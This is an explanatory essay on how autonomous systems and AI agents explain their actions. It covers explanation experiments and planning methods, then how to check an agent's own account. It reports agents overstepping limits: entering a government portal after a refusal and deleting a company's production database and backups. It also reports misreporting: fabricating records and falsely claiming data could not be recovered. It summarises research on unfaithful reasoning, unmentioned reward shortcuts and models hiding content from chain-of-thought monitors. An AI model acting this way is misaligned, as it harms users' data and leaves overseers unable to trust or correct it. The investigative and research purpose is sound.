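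The judges rated explanations by purpose and by mechanism slightly above counterfactual ones, by 0.09 and 0.10 respectively. Ratings varied far more within each type. Among answers to the prompt about purpose for the car at the crossing, one about obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe averaged 4.8 out of 5, while "It just followed the directions" averaged 2.06.

Gyevnar and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they compared answers by how much each seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions, instead of by prompt. This predicted the judges' ratings of quality and trust better than anything else they measured. Even when asked only to describe what the car did, the writers used phrases that express purpose, such as "to let" or "in order to", in 38% of their descriptions.

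The two experiments can be reconciled because a purpose is informative to people who don't already know it. Wang's volunteers knew the robot's goal, but nobody told the judges in the driving experiment where the blue car was going. The good answers about driving also mentioned the circumstance along with the aim, as in stopping to protect pedestrians.

Earlier experiments, which Gyevnar and colleagues describe, found that people preferred counterfactual explanations of simple decisions. For example, when a program judged whether somebody was over the alcohol limit for driving, people liked being told that the person would have been under the limit if they had drunk three units. But Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people treat a complex system such as a self-driving car as an agent with aims, and so want to hear about those aims.

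The wording of the prompts may also have affected the result. Asking for changes to a scene is not quite the same as asking why the car behaved as it did, and that alone may have made the answers poor explanations. But the purpose prompt asked why the car did one thing and not another, which is a contrastive question, so the result is no reason to avoid contrastive answers.

Half the writers read that the blue car was self-driving, and half read only that it was a car. The judges rated the two sets of answers about equally and saw as much purpose in one as in the other. Gyevnar and colleagues take this as a sign that people are as comfortable ascribing purposes to machines as to human drivers. The result is good evidence about the writers but weaker evidence about the judges, because all the judges answered questions about a self-driving car.

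Gyevnar and colleagues also warn that a company could exploit this preference. After a crash, an account of what the car "wanted" might draw attention away from the people who designed it. To avoid this, whoever writes the account could say who set each purpose. For example, "The car slowed to protect pedestrians, a priority its developers had set" is as easy to follow as "The car slowed to protect pedestrians", and it lets the listener know whom to ask next.

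### After a failure

Surprise and failure often occur together, but they call for different explanations. If a robot surprises its owner by opening the dishwasher first, she can wait, because it will still load the cups. But if it drops a cup, she has to decide whether to help, have it try again or stop using the robot.

Han and Yanco studied a small failure of this kind in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020). They showed 372 people videos of Baxter, a two-armed robot, failing to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach. The six versions differed in how the robot moved and whether it shook its head. People wanted an explanation in all six, even though the movements gave different amounts of information about what was wrong.

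Baxter's movements did change what people asked. When it shook its head and left its arms still, people asked why it had disobeyed. When it kept moving its arm, they asked what it was trying to do, and when it did nothing, they asked about its earlier behaviour. The head shake was supposed to mean "I can't", but some people evidently took it as "I won't". The Medicare portal's refusal was ambiguous in the same way, but there the machine had to interpret it.

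Words seem to be necessary, then, but gestures still help. Kumar (2021), in *Understandable Robots*, cites a later study by Han and colleagues as suggesting that non-verbal signals alone do not adequately explain what a robot is doing. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) reports that, in pilot studies, people who heard only a brief spoken explanation also needed a physical signal to understand what had failed, so the researchers made the robot shake its head at every failure.

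How much the robot should then say is less clear. *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (2023) sets out four levels of explanation for a robot arm that fails to pick up, carry or place household objects. At the lowest, the robot only acts out the failure and shakes its head. At the second, it might say that it has dropped a bag and ask the person to take it. At the third, it adds the cause, for instance that the bag was too heavy. At the highest, it also mentions the last step that went well, for instance that it had picked up the bag before dropping it.

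Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested such additions on 30 simulated failures. People first watched a robot succeed three times, then tried to understand some failures without help. They then saw twelve more failures, with either one type of explanation or none. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, context and recent history improve people's understanding, especially when they have to help the robot recover.

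The length of an explanation matters less than whether each addition helps the listener decide what to do. The experiments seem to conflict on length because they added different things. In the kitchen, an extra action lowered usefulness ratings from 4.38 to 4.06, but it was redundant because the closed door had already settled the matter. The history in the failure experiments helps the person find where the task went wrong, which she needs to know to fix it. Longer answers also scored better in the driving experiment, but the shortest ones there were probably careless.

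Politeness may do little to soften people's reaction to a robot's failure. In a preliminary experiment by Kumar, a polite robot brought the wrong cubes, and people who expected robots not to make mistakes formed a poor opinion of it. A robot's apology is likely to lose its effect faster than an explanation, since it adds no information the second time. But an explanation loses its effect too. If a robot repeats a week later that the cup was out of reach, its owner will want to know why nobody has moved the cup or repaired the arm, and she will need a promise to fix the problem from somebody who can carry it out.

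### When the listener has lost something

The participants in these experiments were uninjured bystanders, mostly curious ones. The cups in the kitchen didn't belong to Wang's volunteers, the people who saw Baxter fail were watching an online video, and those who judged the blue car saw it from above rather than from a pedestrian's position. Someone whose leg had been broken by the car might also prefer an explanation that mentions its purpose, or might find it insulting to hear that the car was trying to save time.

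To settle this, researchers would have to interview people after real incidents, or study complaints and the replies to them. Such cases are harder to compare because each has its own injury, delay and history of dealings with the company. But larger samples of the same kind would not be enough. A few unusual people shift an average of 382 judges less than an average of 33 volunteers, but the larger sample still measures what onlookers like.

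The ratings also measure satisfaction, and an explanation can satisfy people without helping them. Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explaining a car's actions by their purpose makes people better at predicting what it will do next. That ability matters more than satisfaction to a passenger deciding whether to ride in the car again.

People who have been harmed also have more reason to doubt what they hear. According to Malle, listeners test a stated reason against what they know of the person, the situation and ordinary behaviour. If Anne says she went to the kitchen to get water for Ben's plants, he may ask since when she has cared about them, or point out that they aren't dry. The volunteers in the kitchen study had no reason to check whether the dishwasher door was really closed, whereas Services Australia had plenty of reason to check what OpenAI told it. The company's account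 of whether the agent had accessed credentials changed within three weeks.

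## Building an answer to "why did you do that?"

A robot can explain a decision only if its designers made it keep the information the explanation needs. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) set out what this requires for a system that receives instructions, works for a long time with little or no contact, and answers questions afterwards. Their example is a military robot debriefed by its supervisor after a mission. They thought this far harder than explaining single choices as they come up, as a product-recommendation program might. The Medicare agent's run was the harder kind to explain, since OpenAI examined it only weeks afterwards.

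### What the system has to keep

Langley and colleagues ask for four abilities. The system must explain its planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each and why it chose as it did. It must report the actions it carried out in as much detail as the listener wants. It must explain how it adapted when events departed from the plan and, on request, what it would have done in other circumstances. It must do all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people recognise, however it represents the information internally.

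For the Medicare agent, the departure from the plan matters most. A report of only its actions would show the portal's refusal followed by the entry, but not whether the agent ever generated the option of stopping, or why it dropped that option.

To have these abilities, a system needs three components: a way to represent the state of the world, its choices and the criteria behind them; a memory of its decisions, including the options it rejected and the reasons; and a way to find the relevant part of that memory and turn it into an answer. The system has to record its decisions as it makes them, because an ordinary log lists only what a program did and omits the options it considered and dropped.

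In 2017 Langley and colleagues knew of no system with all four abilities. They wanted people to judge any future system by rating its answers and, as a harder test, by seeing whether its explanations let them predict what it would do next.

Several researchers have proposed giving robots a button that a user can press to ask for an explanation. In *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues built a prototype for software agents with a belief-desire-intention design by adapting a debugging tool. As the agent runs, the tool records each key event, such as a new belief or the choice of a plan. This slows the agent much less than saving its whole state at every step, but still lets someone later reconstruct its state at any moment.

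The prototype answers a question by working backwards through these events. Suppose a robot has lifted some rubble. It did so because it had selected a plan that included lifting. It selected that plan because something triggered the plan and the plan's conditions held. Those conditions held because the robot had perceived them or an earlier plan had brought them about. The chain could run back to the moment somebody switched the robot on, so the explanation stops at the reason for choosing the plan unless the user clicks for more. For each application, developers write a small dictionary that turns the program's symbols into ordinary phrases.

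Koeman and colleagues tried this on a program that guides an unmanned aircraft around oil rigs. Its developers thought the explanations would be useful to the people who operate such aircraft. That is encouraging, but the developers already understood the program, and the operators had not yet tried it.

Many machines also make decisions in several parts of the system at once. Winikoff's *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* describes a hypothetical self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. An investigator asks why it did not stop. The car replies that another car was close behind and that it could not perform any other manoeuvre. She asks why not, and eventually finds that the car had prioritised avoiding other cars because its image software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, who was carrying packages, as a human. The car's first reply may have been accurate, but if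 she had stopped there, she would have missed the main fault.

Winikoff proposes giving each component its own recorder and its own program for explaining what it did, with a single interface that passes questions on to these programs. He leaves several problems open, including which component to ask when three of them contributed to a decision, how much to store, and how to make the recorders tamper-proof. Tampering is a particular worry when the company whose conduct is in question also holds the records, as OpenAI does.

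Questions about what a system did *not* do are even harder to answer, because someone has to know what the alternatives were. Koeman's prototype cannot answer such questions. One solution is for the designers to list the alternatives in advance.

### The goal-plan tree

A goal-plan tree is a standard way to represent what a belief-desire-intention agent can do. It has a goal at the top. Below each goal are either steps, all of which the agent must carry out, or options, of which it picks one. At the bottom are actions, each with conditions that must hold before it and results that hold after it.

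Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, use the example of an agent that wants coffee at a university. The kitchen has free but bad coffee, and its machine needs a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann's office has good free coffee, but only when she is in. The shop sells very good coffee.

Their method builds explanations from three main types of factor, taken from Malle's account of how people give reasons. A desire is a goal the agent was pursuing. A belief is a condition the agent took to be true or false when it acted. A valuing is a preference for one option over another. Malle distinguishes valuings from beliefs and desires. In two surveys, people tended to rank explanations higher when they included valuings.

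Suppose the agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague's card was also available, the agent had money, and Ann was out. Someone asks why the agent fetched its own card. The program starts from that action and works up the goal tree, collecting the goals above the action and the conditions that made it possible. Wherever the agent had to choose, the program also collects the reasons it didn't take the other options. It gives the failed condition as a belief if an option was unavailable, or a valuing (that the agent preferred what it chose) if the option was available. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) works through this example and gets six factors.

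| Factor | Type | Why it is in the full answer | If the foil is "a colleague's card" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wanted coffee from the kitchen | Desire | Fetching the card was a step towards this | Dropped |
| It had its own card | Belief | It could not have fetched the card otherwise | Kept |
| A staff card was available | Belief | The kitchen was an option only on this condition | Dropped |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | This ruled out coffee from the office | Dropped |
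| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | It could have used either | Kept |
| It preferred the kitchen to the shop | Valuing | It had money, so it could have gone to the shop | Dropped |

The list omits the wish for coffee in general because wanting kitchen coffee already implies it. The answer also depends on the type of choice. If the designer has the agent consider its options in a fixed order, the program mentions only the unavailable options that came earlier in that order.

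*Why Bad Coffee?* also allows for failed attempts. If the agent walks to Ann's office, finds that she has just left and goes to the shop instead, its explanation includes the failed attempt. An explanation of the Medicare entry would likewise need to include the agent's earlier failure to get data from another agency.

### Narrowing the answer with a foil

Six factors are too many for someone who only wants to know why the agent did not borrow a card, so Winikoff uses the foil to filter them. The program compares the path down the tree to the action with the path to the foil and finds the lowest point where they split, which here is the choice between the two cards. It keeps the reasons for that choice and drops the ones higher up, because wanting kitchen coffee would have been just as good a reason to borrow a card. This leaves the two factors that the table marks as kept.

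The filter also removes the conditions for earlier actions. Winikoff bases this on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, and assumes that someone who asks about a particular step found everything before it unsurprising. That assumption is reasonable for a colleague who has been watching the agent, but someone the agent has harmed may have seen only the last step. An official at Services Australia would have seen only what reached the portal, not what the agent had tried elsewhere.

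How many factors the foil removes depends on where it is in the tree. If someone asks why the agent fetched its card rather than going to the shop, the two paths split at the top, and Winikoff's rules keep all six factors, including the preference for its own card over a colleague's, which has nothing to do with the shop. A better filter would also check whether each factor is relevant to the option the questioner mentioned.

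People often leave the foil unstated. The program then lists every action the agent could have started with instead, and drops a factor only if all of those foils would remove it. In the coffee example, the shop is on the list, so the program drops nothing and the questioner hears all six factors again. Winikoff advises designers to have users state the foil, and this example supports that advice.

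If the Medicare agent had used a tree in which a refusal led to a choice between reporting failure and looking for another way in, there would be a short answer to why it entered the portal rather than reporting failure. The answer would list the conditions that made entry possible and, if both options were open, a preference for entering. This would embarrass the developer, but engineers could use it to identify which preference to change.

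### Whether shorter answers help

To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, and compared the full explanation of every action with the contrastive one for each valid foil. When full explanations grew beyond ten factors, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly the same. The comparison used one known foil at a time, so the reduction in length is probably smaller when users don't state the foil.

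He then tested the explanations on people he recruited online. He received 161 responses and analysed 104, after removing people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Each person read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. About a third saw full explanations, a third saw contrastive ones and a third saw none.

People who saw contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who saw full ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median trust was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. The medians for full explanations were 3.0 and 3.17, though the paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which system. Neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation, for which the medians were 3.33 and 3.5. In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were significantly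 less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off.

In the same two scenarios, the contrastive explanations used foils that readers had probably not thought of. In one, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation for flipping it this way rather than tossing it was only that the robot had a spatula. Winikoff thinks readers may not have considered tossing likely. The full explanation also included the fact that the first side was ready. In the other scenario, a drone that has agreed to guide a rescuer heads for a charging station because its battery is low. Readers might well wonder why it was not guiding the rescuer, but the contrastive explanation addressed why it was moving towards the station rather than charging, and so left out the low battery.

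When people compared the two explanations of these scenarios side by side, they preferred the full one, even though it was the one associated with less confidence in the system than giving no explanation. In the remaining four scenarios, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two and had no clear preference in the other two.

In the experiment's last two drone scenarios, the full explanation mentions guiding a rescuer, although the drone had agreed to deliver supplies. Readers who noticed this had good reason to trust the drone less, regardless of the explanation's length. Contrastive explanations made people feel they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.04), and six independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a quarter of the time.

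More trust is not always better. The robots in these scenarios behaved sensibly, so people were right to trust them, but after a failure a good explanation may need to reduce trust. Winikoff cites an earlier study of self-driving cars by Daniel Omeiza and colleagues that is more relevant to judging an incident. In that study, contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding, but people who received them were better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

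### Correcting the listener's model

Winikoff's method builds the answer from the system's reasons. Other researchers build it from what the listener has got wrong, the point where events diverged from her expectations, or what would have happened if something had been different. The table compares what each method needs and returns.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-plan tree | The tree, a trace and preferably a stated foil | The desires, beliefs and valuings behind an action |
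| Model reconciliation | The system's model of the task and an estimate of the listener's | A small set of corrections that makes the plan look best to the listener too |
| Dialogue | A trace and a list of plans from each side | The perception, plan or priority on which the two sides differ |
| AXIS | A simulator of the surroundings and everyone acting in them, and a language model | A summary of which changes would have led to different behaviour |

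Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced model reconciliation in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). They criticized systems for explaining their plans in a "soliloquy", using only their own model of the task, when the listener's model might be very different. They proposed that the system suggest changes to the listener's model until the system's plan is also the best one in that model.

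Say a hospital robot takes an 80-metre route to the pharmacy when a nurse expected it to take a 50-metre route through a fire door. If plans are compared by distance, the robot's plan is 30 metres longer than the best plan in her model. The robot's model includes the fact that the door is locked, and hers does not. Once she knows this, she can rule out the short route, so the best plan in her model is also 80 metres and the gap is zero. The robot may also have recorded that a lift is broken, but it does not need to mention this if neither route uses the lift.

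*Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) defines this in general terms. Let R be the robot's model, H the human's model and π the robot's plan, which is optimal in R. An explanation is a set of changes to H, all of them taken from R, that produces a new model H′ in which

cost(π, H′) − best(H′) < cost(π, H) − best(H)

where best(H) is the cost of the cheapest plan in H. When the left side reaches zero, the plan is optimal for the listener too.

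Several sets of corrections may be equally small. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some more than others, even when they are equivalent in theory. Even after a small set of corrections, the listener may learn one more fact and find the plan puzzling again. According to *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Chakraborti and colleagues also generate monotonic explanations, which remain sufficient however much more of the robot's model the listener learns.

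The 2017 method assumes that the system knows the listener's model. Sarath Sreedharan later extended it to cover a range of models the listener might have. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) suggests approximating the listener's model from past interactions. This could work for a nurse who sees the robot every day, but there are no past interactions with a stranger whose website an agent has just entered. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* instead uses the listener's contrastive questions to add constraints to the planning problem. For example, if the nurse asked why the robot did not use the fire door, the planner would have to find a plan that does.

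More seriously, the method corrects only the listener, because it presumes that the robot's model is right. If the door is unlocked, the robot will still tell the nurse that it is locked. Services Australia expected a refusal to keep people out. If the agent's model had no such rule, reconciliation would treat the difference as a gap in the agency's understanding, when most people would call it a defect in the agent.

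### Finding where expectations diverged

A dialogue can locate a disagreement without settling who is right. In Dennis and Oren (2021), *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, two participants each have their own version of what the agent perceived, which plans it had and which plans took priority. One asks why an action did or did not happen, and they question each other backwards through time until they find where their versions differ.

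In one example, a robot, perhaps a Mars rover, should drive to a waypoint and then on to a site where it will drill for a sample, but it stops at the waypoint. The human asks why it did not continue, and the robot asks why she thinks it should have. She cites a plan with three conditions: the robot was at the waypoint, it had the goal of reaching the drilling site, and the terrain was safe. The robot accepts the first two but disputes the third. When she asks why, it replies that it perceived the terrain as unsafe at step 15, two steps before she expected it to move.

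Another robot, at a site such as a nuclear waste store, inspects the barrels when the human expected it to inspect the wall. The schedule included both jobs. The dialogue ends when she says that in her version the wall takes priority. In this case the robot has perceived everything correctly, and she may well be right about which job it should do first.

Dennis and Oren sketch a proof that these dialogues always end, because the questions keep moving to earlier moments and eventually reach the start of the run. They also argue that if the participants disagree about which action took place, some dialogue will reveal the cause: a plan that one of them lacks, or a difference in their priorities or in what they perceived.

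This would be very useful in the Medicare case, where outsiders cannot tell which of three defects the agent had. It may have had no plan for stopping after a refusal. It may have had one but prioritized finding another route. Or it may have had such a plan but not recognized the refusal as a prohibition. Engineers would fix the first defect by adding a plan, the second by changing the order of plans, and the third by improving how the agent interprets what websites return.

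The method is not yet ready for use with real people. Both speakers in the examples were programs, including the one labelled "human", and they communicated in the notation of the agent's code. Dennis and Oren assume that neither participant forgets a belief or misapplies a rule, but an official dealing with a breach may well do either. A dialogue may also find only one disagreement, so the participants have to update their versions and start again to find the next.

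### Querying a simulator

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues explain behaviour by changing the situation and seeing what happens (*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, 2026). Their method, AXIS, uses a language model to query a simulator and summarise the results.

AXIS draws on a theory of how people select causes. If a drunk driver crashes into a tree, people are more likely to blame the drink than the tree because, according to the theory, they imagine similar situations and look for which factors tend to accompany the crash. The driver would probably have crashed even without the tree, but not if he had been sober.

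In one test, a car changes to the left lane after another car cuts in front of it and slows down to turn right. A user asks why the first car changed lanes. The language model can have the simulator remove a vehicle, add one, make one behave differently from a chosen moment on, or report what one was doing. When the model removes the car that cut in, the first car stays in its lane. When the model keeps that car and makes the first car stay in its lane, the first car loses speed and safety in the simulation. After at most ten rounds, the model writes a final explanation from these results. Without the simulator, a model given the same scene wrongly claimed that the other car had moved ahead and created space.

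Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with five language models. AXIS raised correctness scores with all five models, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Its explanations improved predictions of where the car was heading with four of the models, but improved predictions of the car's next action with only two.

These gains may be smaller than they look. Another language model did all the scoring and predicting, in place of human participants. AXIS also produces an explanation in every round, and Gyevnár and colleagues reported the one with the best combined score for correctness and preference. They had no such choice of explanations for the models working without a simulator.

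AXIS had the most trouble with unusual events. When another driver behaved irrationally, the language models mostly left this out of their explanations, and they never proposed simulating irrational behaviour. They also struggled with vehicles hidden from view, even though their instructions included this possibility. Unfortunately, accident investigators often deal with drivers who acted foolishly and hazards that nobody saw.

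A simulator could still help with the Medicare entry. Engineers could run the same model many times against a copy of the portal, changing only the refusal to state plainly that the files were closed to the public. If the agent then stopped much more often, it had probably failed to identify the original refusal as a prohibition. If it carried on just as often, the wording was probably not the problem. But OpenAI has the model and Services Australia has the portal, so they would have to cooperate. They would also have to reproduce the other websites the agent used well enough for it to behave as it did in June.

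### When there are no plans to consult

Someone has to build what these methods depend on before they can be used. Goal-plan trees, model reconciliation and dialogue need explicit goals and plans. AXIS doesn't need the plans, but it needs a simulator that behaves like the world, including the other people and machines in it. Langley and colleagues also assumed that their systems would plan by searching through explicit possibilities, and warned in 2017 that the growing use of statistical learning was making explanation harder.

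Agents built on large language models have made this problem more pressing. Their developers usually give them a task in words and some tools, without writing a tree of options or a ranked list of plans. Such an agent can write a plan or an explanation of its behaviour, but investigators have to test whether that text matches what produced the behaviour.

Winikoff suggests that researchers could extend his method by building a graph of how an agent behaves in different situations and using it to ascribe beliefs and intentions to the agent. Victor Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues have already done this for plain "why" questions. The explanations would be in familiar terms, but the intentions in them would be inferred from what the agent usually does. These inferences would be least reliable for something the agent had done only once, which may be what people want explained.

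Developers could also put explicit rules at the points where they expect trouble. For example, the software that connects a language model to the internet could apply a fixed rule after every refusal to determine whether the agent stops, asks a person or tries another public source. If the software recorded the options and the rule, an engineer could answer a contrastive question about any refusal in much the way Winikoff describes. For steps nobody had anticipated, she would still have to reconstruct the reasons from the trace.

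## Checking whether the system's own account is true

When someone asks a language-model agent why it did something, it will almost always answer, and the answer usually reads well, which makes it easy to believe. Two incidents with coding agents show why an investigator should still check whether the answer is true.

### Two accounts after the event

PocketOS, a Texas company, makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* relays the account that the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X. The agent encountered a mismatched credential during a routine task and deleted the database to fix it. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote what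 he called a "confession", listing the safety rules it had broken. It said it had guessed instead of verifying, acted without permission and not fully understood the system. PocketOS has since restored a partial backup, which is hard to reconcile with the report that all the backups were deleted, so the human account needs checking as well.

The other incident happened in July 2025, when an investor was building a prototype with an agent from the software company Replit. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells it from Fortune's coverage. The investor had set limits, some in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, and it also made up about 4,000 user records. When he asked whether he could get the data back, the agent wrongly told him he could not.

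A confession normally carries weight because the person making it was present and has something to lose. A language model has no job or reputation to protect, and it is doubtful how far it was present. It generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next from the text so far. When Crane asked his question, that text presumably included the agent's instructions, the commands it had run and the question itself, which invited an admission. A stranger with the same transcript could have written a similar list of broken rules. The computation that selected the deletion was over, and nothing in how the model works requires the new text to describe it.

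Some trace of that computation may survive, because a model usually stores intermediate results for text it has already processed and uses them when it continues. The agent's later account could therefore contain information that isn't in the transcript, but an investigator can't assume that it does. One easy test is to give the transcript to a different model and ask it why the agent acted as it did. If the two accounts match, the agent's account probably adds nothing to the transcript.

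The Replit agent's mistake was simpler, since a claim that data can't be recovered can be tested by trying to recover it. The agent may have had no information about the company's backups and generated a plausible answer anyway. Its claim was false whether or not anything in its processing amounted to an intention to deceive, and a user who believed it might have given up on his data.

### What models leave out of their reasoning

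Many models now write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can leave out what decided the answer or action, even though it seems like better evidence than a confession because it comes before the action. It is often the longest part of an agent's trace.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and colleagues, showed that a model's explanation of its answer can leave out something that influenced the answer. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both now long out of date, multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples arranged so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose (A) more often, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. In their written reasoning, they justified the wrong answers on other grounds. The researchers read 426 explanations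 of biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

Anthropic repeated the idea in 2025 with models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers asked each question twice, once with a hint towards a particular answer and once without. The hint might be a remark that a professor favoured that answer, or a note giving an answer obtained through unauthorised access. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For hints that involved something improper, the figures were 20% and 29%. Claude's reasoning was also longer on average when it omitted the hint than when it mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation is not a sign of a more honest one.

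In a further experiment, the Anthropic team trained models on tasks with a built-in shortcut that let them earn reward without doing the work properly. The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

A model can answer most of the questions in these experiments without writing much down, but on a long task it has to keep its intermediate results somewhere. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, accept that a chain of thought isn't necessarily faithful, but point out that the model uses it as a scratchpad and can solve some tasks only if certain content appears there. They still consider it one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions.

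An investigator should therefore give more weight to what an agent's reasoning includes than to what it leaves out. If an agent writes "the files are closed, so I will try another way in" and then does that, the text is fairly good evidence of what led to the action. If the reasoning never mentions a prohibition, that is weak evidence that the agent failed to register one. So even a complete chain of thought might not settle whether the Medicare agent registered the portal's refusal as a prohibition.

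The evidence may also be getting worse. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, meaning that someone reading the reasoning is less likely to detect misbehaviour. The company relies on such reading, since the plan of action in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in includes more monitoring of chains of thought. Reid and colleagues warn that if developers penalise models for what a monitor finds in their reasoning, training may teach the models to keep such content out of it.

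### Introspection and trained confessions

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) also compares what a model does internally with the model's own description of it. The paper traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the units and carrying the one. This is how textbooks explain addition. The model presumably learned the explanation from such texts but learned to add in another way.

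Models may still have some access to their own states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's processing and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears directly on confessions. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to write that. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier processing, it was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes made up a reason for writing it, though it had never chosen the word. The model was apparently using information about its earlier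 state, which someone reading only the transcript couldn't do, but it was also easy to mislead.

Harry Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took a more practical approach and tested whether a model's explanations help an observer predict what it will do in similar cases. Across 18 models, the explanations improved predictions by 11 to 37% on a normalised scale. They also helped more than explanations of the same behaviour written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that they contained some self-knowledge. But between 5 and 15% were seriously misleading. That rate is tolerable for someone who wants a general idea of how a model decides, but more of a problem for someone who has one explanation of one disaster and can't tell whether it is misleading.

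Developers can also train models to report their own violations. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one method. After its main answer, a version of GPT-5 wrote a second text that listed the instructions it should have followed and stated whether it had. The training rewarded this text only for honesty, and an admission did not reduce the reward for the main answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average.

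That result is encouraging, but the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model broke no rule, so the share of violations it failed to admit must be higher. OpenAI also found that many missed confessions happened because the model did not recognise that it had done anything wrong. If the Medicare agent took the refusal for an ordinary error, this kind of training would not have led it to confess.

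Accurate reporting remains hard even for new models. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly for this reason. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model fell short in staying within its authority and in reporting its work to the user (*"Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it"*).

### A procedure for checking

An investigator can use a system's account as a list of claims to test, without trusting it. The order of the steps matters because some can destroy evidence that others need.

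1. Preserve the records before questioning the system. Copy the instructions, the reasoning, the commands and their results, and note the exact version of the model. An agent that is still running may overwrite files, and a long conversation may push the early part of the task out of the text the model can use.
2. Take the system's account. Ask an open question first ("What happened before the deletion?") and save the answer, since "Why did you break the rules?" already suggests a confession. Ask again in a fresh copy of the session to see whether the account changes.
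3. Break the account into separate claims. "I guessed and deleted the database without permission" contains at least three.
4. Compare each claim with a record that the system did not write.
5. Rerun the task in a sealed copy of the environment, changing one factor at a time.
6. State which claims the evidence confirms, which it contradicts and which it leaves open.

The table applies the third and fourth steps to the two incidents. The last row is a claim Huang makes about the Replit agent, and the claim needs to be checked in the same way.

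| Claim | Record that could test it | What the comparison can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The PocketOS agent acted without permission | The user's instructions and approvals | Whether anybody approved the deletion |
| It guessed instead of verifying | The commands it ran before the deletion | Whether it ran a check, but not what it took to be true |
| It broke particular safety rules | Its instructions as they stood that day | Whether the rules were there, but not whether they had any influence |
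| The Replit data was unrecoverable | An attempt to restore the data | That the claim was false |
| The Replit agent made up user records to cover the damage | The times of the deletion and of the false records | If the false records came first, they cannot have been a cover-up; if they came afterwards, the motive is still open |

Logs are good evidence of what happened and in what order, but much weaker evidence of why. Engineers can test a suspected cause by rerunning the task. Suppose they suspect that the PocketOS agent deleted the database because of the mismatched credential. They could run the task 40 times with the mismatch and 40 times without it. If the agent deleted the database in 12 of the runs with the mismatch and 3 of the runs without it, the mismatch very probably made a difference. It can't have been the whole cause, because some deletions happened without it.

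Reruns are harder to interpret when the agent doesn't repeat the deletion. If it behaves well in all 40, the true rate of deletion could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that runs the agent thousands of times would see many deletions. The investigators may also have failed to reproduce the condition that led to the original deletion. They can then conclude only that the cause is unknown, even if the agent's confession gives a clear explanation.

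### Records that the system cannot write

The fourth step depends on an independent record. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system should carry a device like an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record what the machine sensed and did, along with relevant information about its internal state. They argued that without one, it would be very hard to find out why a robot caused an accident, and therefore to hold anyone accountable.

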